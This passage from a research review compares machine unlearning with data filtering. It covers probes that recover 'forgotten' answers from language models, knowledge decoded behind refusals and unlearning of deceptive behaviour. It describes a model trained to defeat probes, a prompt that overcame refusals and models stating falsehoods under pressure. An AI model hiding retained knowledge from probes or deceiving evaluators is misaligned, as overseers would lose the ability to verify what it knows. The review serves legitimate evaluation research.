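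A correlation over ten averages could have other causes, so the researchers added the missing features to the activations of the SalUn networks. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and on a second task, recognising pet breeds, whereas adding random features did not.

For pretraining filters, this means that filtering can change more than the targeted concept, because the model fits all its features to a different body of text. Some of the language model results described earlier look like examples. Models trained without medical text treated "cold" as meaning only low temperature, and a filter aimed at other grammatical rules accidentally improved a model's use of "wanna". A filtered model can therefore score the same as the unfiltered model on law or common sense while computing the answers differently. Probes and steering directions fitted to the unfiltered model will probably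 need to be refitted for the filtered one.

The flower experiment also favours filtering over unlearning where neighbouring abilities are concerned, because a retrained network can build new features for what remains, while an edited one has to make do with the old ones. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, derive a lower limit on the damage from editing image generators. If a fraction κ of the region that a concept occupies in the activations overlaps with other concepts, then robustly erasing it must shift the activations for other concepts by at least

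κ(1 − ε) / L

on average, where ε is the remaining chance of producing the erased concept and L is how sharply the output responds to changes in the activations. They estimated κ at 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs. A thorough erasure method preserved 32% of the ability to draw related concepts after erasing castles, but only 2% after erasing dogs. The limit depends on the overlap in the model being edited, so it doesn't directly apply to a model trained afresh on filtered data.

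### Reading forgotten answers from a language model

Researchers have mostly probed unlearned language models without comparing them to a model retrained on the remaining data. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* uses a probe that generates text instead of a linear probe. At each layer, the researchers trained a copy of the model's output layer to produce the forgotten answers, using 80% of the questions, and tested it on the other 20%. When asked what year a television presenter had hosted Elton John's stag party, three unlearned models answered with the wrong year, but the probes produced the right one, 2005, from a layer near the end.

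The same pattern appeared on three benchmarks, including biothreat questions rewritten to require free-form answers. On those, RMU had looked successful when tested with a linear probe, but the writing probe recovered more knowledge from the RMU model than from some other unlearned models. A linear probe that chooses among four options can therefore miss knowledge that a more powerful probe recovers.

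A more powerful probe can also learn more from its own training data, and the output layer of a model with 7 billion weights has over 100 million of them. One benchmark has 400 questions about 20 invented authors, so unless the researchers put all of each author's questions in either the training set or the test set, the probe had trained on other facts about the same people. A model that never learned about these authors would show how much a probe can guess from such hints. Training this reference model would take little compute, because the original model learned the facts in fine-tuning, not pretraining.

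The researchers also trained a model to defeat such probes. On a test of how familiar the forgotten text looks to a model, the original scored −1.8, other unlearned models scored between −3 and −7, and this one scored −104.6. The researchers count the low score as a success, but a reference model that had never read the text might well score close to the others. In that case, a score of −104.6 would show that someone had tampered with the model.

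*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) avoids the problem of a probe that learns the answers. The researchers made a second model unlearn a different set of authors and recorded how this changed its activations. They then used the difference to correct the activations of the first unlearned model. This recovered over half of its lost performance in English and some in other languages, although the correction contained none of the forgotten facts. Unlearning had evidently added a general shift in activations that blocks answers about authors, while leaving much of the knowledge in the model.

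In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, however, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) report that unlearning applied to a model's middle layers removed knowledge from intermediate layers as well as from the output. When they applied RMU near the end of a model, its score on chemistry questions in English stayed at 86%. Near the start, the score fell to 2%, but the model also lost almost all its ability in German and Italian on unrelated subjects. The middle layers worked better, and they located these by using CKA to find where translations of the same text have the most similar activations.

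However, their check on the intermediate layers passes the activations through the model's own output layer, so it can't detect information in a form that this layer doesn't use. The writing probes found the information in such a form. A score of 2% on four-option questions is also far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the chemistry result reflects disruption more than a lack of knowledge, at least for the edit near the start.

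### Knowledge behind a refusal

Models that refuse to answer are an extreme case, because refusal training doesn't aim to remove knowledge. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, gave such models a neutral sentence that named a country, an occupation or a person. Linear probes on the activations could often predict the estimates the models gave about these subjects when a special prompt overcame their refusals. Probes fitted to a model before its refusal training sometimes worked on the finished model too, which suggests that the later training had barely changed how the model represented information from pretraining.

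When unlearning targets a propensity, a surviving representation may even be desirable. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, trained models not to state falsehoods when their instructions put them under pressure to do so. Deception fell from over 50% to under 3% on new questions, and probes showed that the models still represented the pressure. Methods that trained models to answer as if the pressure were absent also stopped the deception, but those models began to ignore harmless instructions. In this case, the developer wants to remove the link between a situation and a response, and the model must still recognise the situation.

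### From image classes to subjects in text

The image results partly carry over to language models. Yong and colleagues limit their conclusions to image classes. A class is much easier to isolate than a subject such as virology, because every picture has one label and deleting 5,000 files removes all the labelled examples of that class.

The training goals differ too. An image classifier gets an explicit reward for pulling all aeroplanes together and away from everything else, so leaving out the class removes the reason to group them. A language model never has to label a text as medical. It can recognise one from its general knowledge of English, which would explain why recognition fell only marginally in the medicine-filtered language models but from 98 to 45% in the classifiers. (The numbers aren't directly comparable, since one probe chose between two labels and the other among ten.)

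Classifiers can also hold more information that doesn't affect their outputs than language models can. A classifier's last layer turns a vector of several hundred numbers into ten scores, so it ignores most directions in the activations. Adding any amount of information along those directions leaves the outputs unchanged, and Yong and colleagues use this fact to prove that identical outputs don't imply identical representations. A language model's last layer turns a few thousand numbers into scores for tens of thousands of tokens, so it may ignore no direction entirely. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* therefore proves a weaker version of the result for language models, which covers directions that hardly affect the output. Earlier layers can hold more information that doesn't affect the output, because later layers can discard it.

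### Objections to retraining as the standard

The main practical objection to comparing an unlearned model with one retrained without the data is the cost of retraining. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the word "unlearning", accepts that nobody will retrain a leading model for a comparison, but argues that this does not justify redefining success as whatever researchers can measure. It recommends either justifying a substitute for the retrained model or making a more modest claim, such as that the unlearned model no longer discloses the material.

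A second objection is that unlearning may be unable to meet the standard. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines the standard as behaviour within a small distance of the retrained model's on any test, and disputes that unlearning can achieve this in general. Many popular methods use only the data to be forgotten. In the shortcut example, the new feature's advantage depends on the retained data, so these methods could miss it.

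The retrained model may also be the wrong target. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates removing the influence of particular examples, which it calls untraining, from removing a behaviour that those examples only illustrate. Retraining without the examples removes their influence by definition, but the model may still learn the behaviour from other data. Similarly, *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that a model retrained without one material may still predict that material's properties well from similar materials.

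If a filtered model learned a dangerous concept from other biology data, an unlearned model that matches it perfectly may be just as dangerous. This matters a great deal to a developer worried about bioweapons, but not to someone with a legal right to have their data deleted, since the retrained model is what they are owed. An unlearned model might also differ from the filtered one in ways that make it no more dangerous. Comparing the two models measures how closely unlearning imitates filtering, and a separate test is needed to establish whether filtering was enough.

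Researchers could now compare unlearning with filtering in the Deep Ignorance models, which suit *RULER*'s record-by-record method because they share starting weights. The filters missed some documents, so the filtered models are imperfect references, but they are the kind of justified substitute that *Position* recommends.
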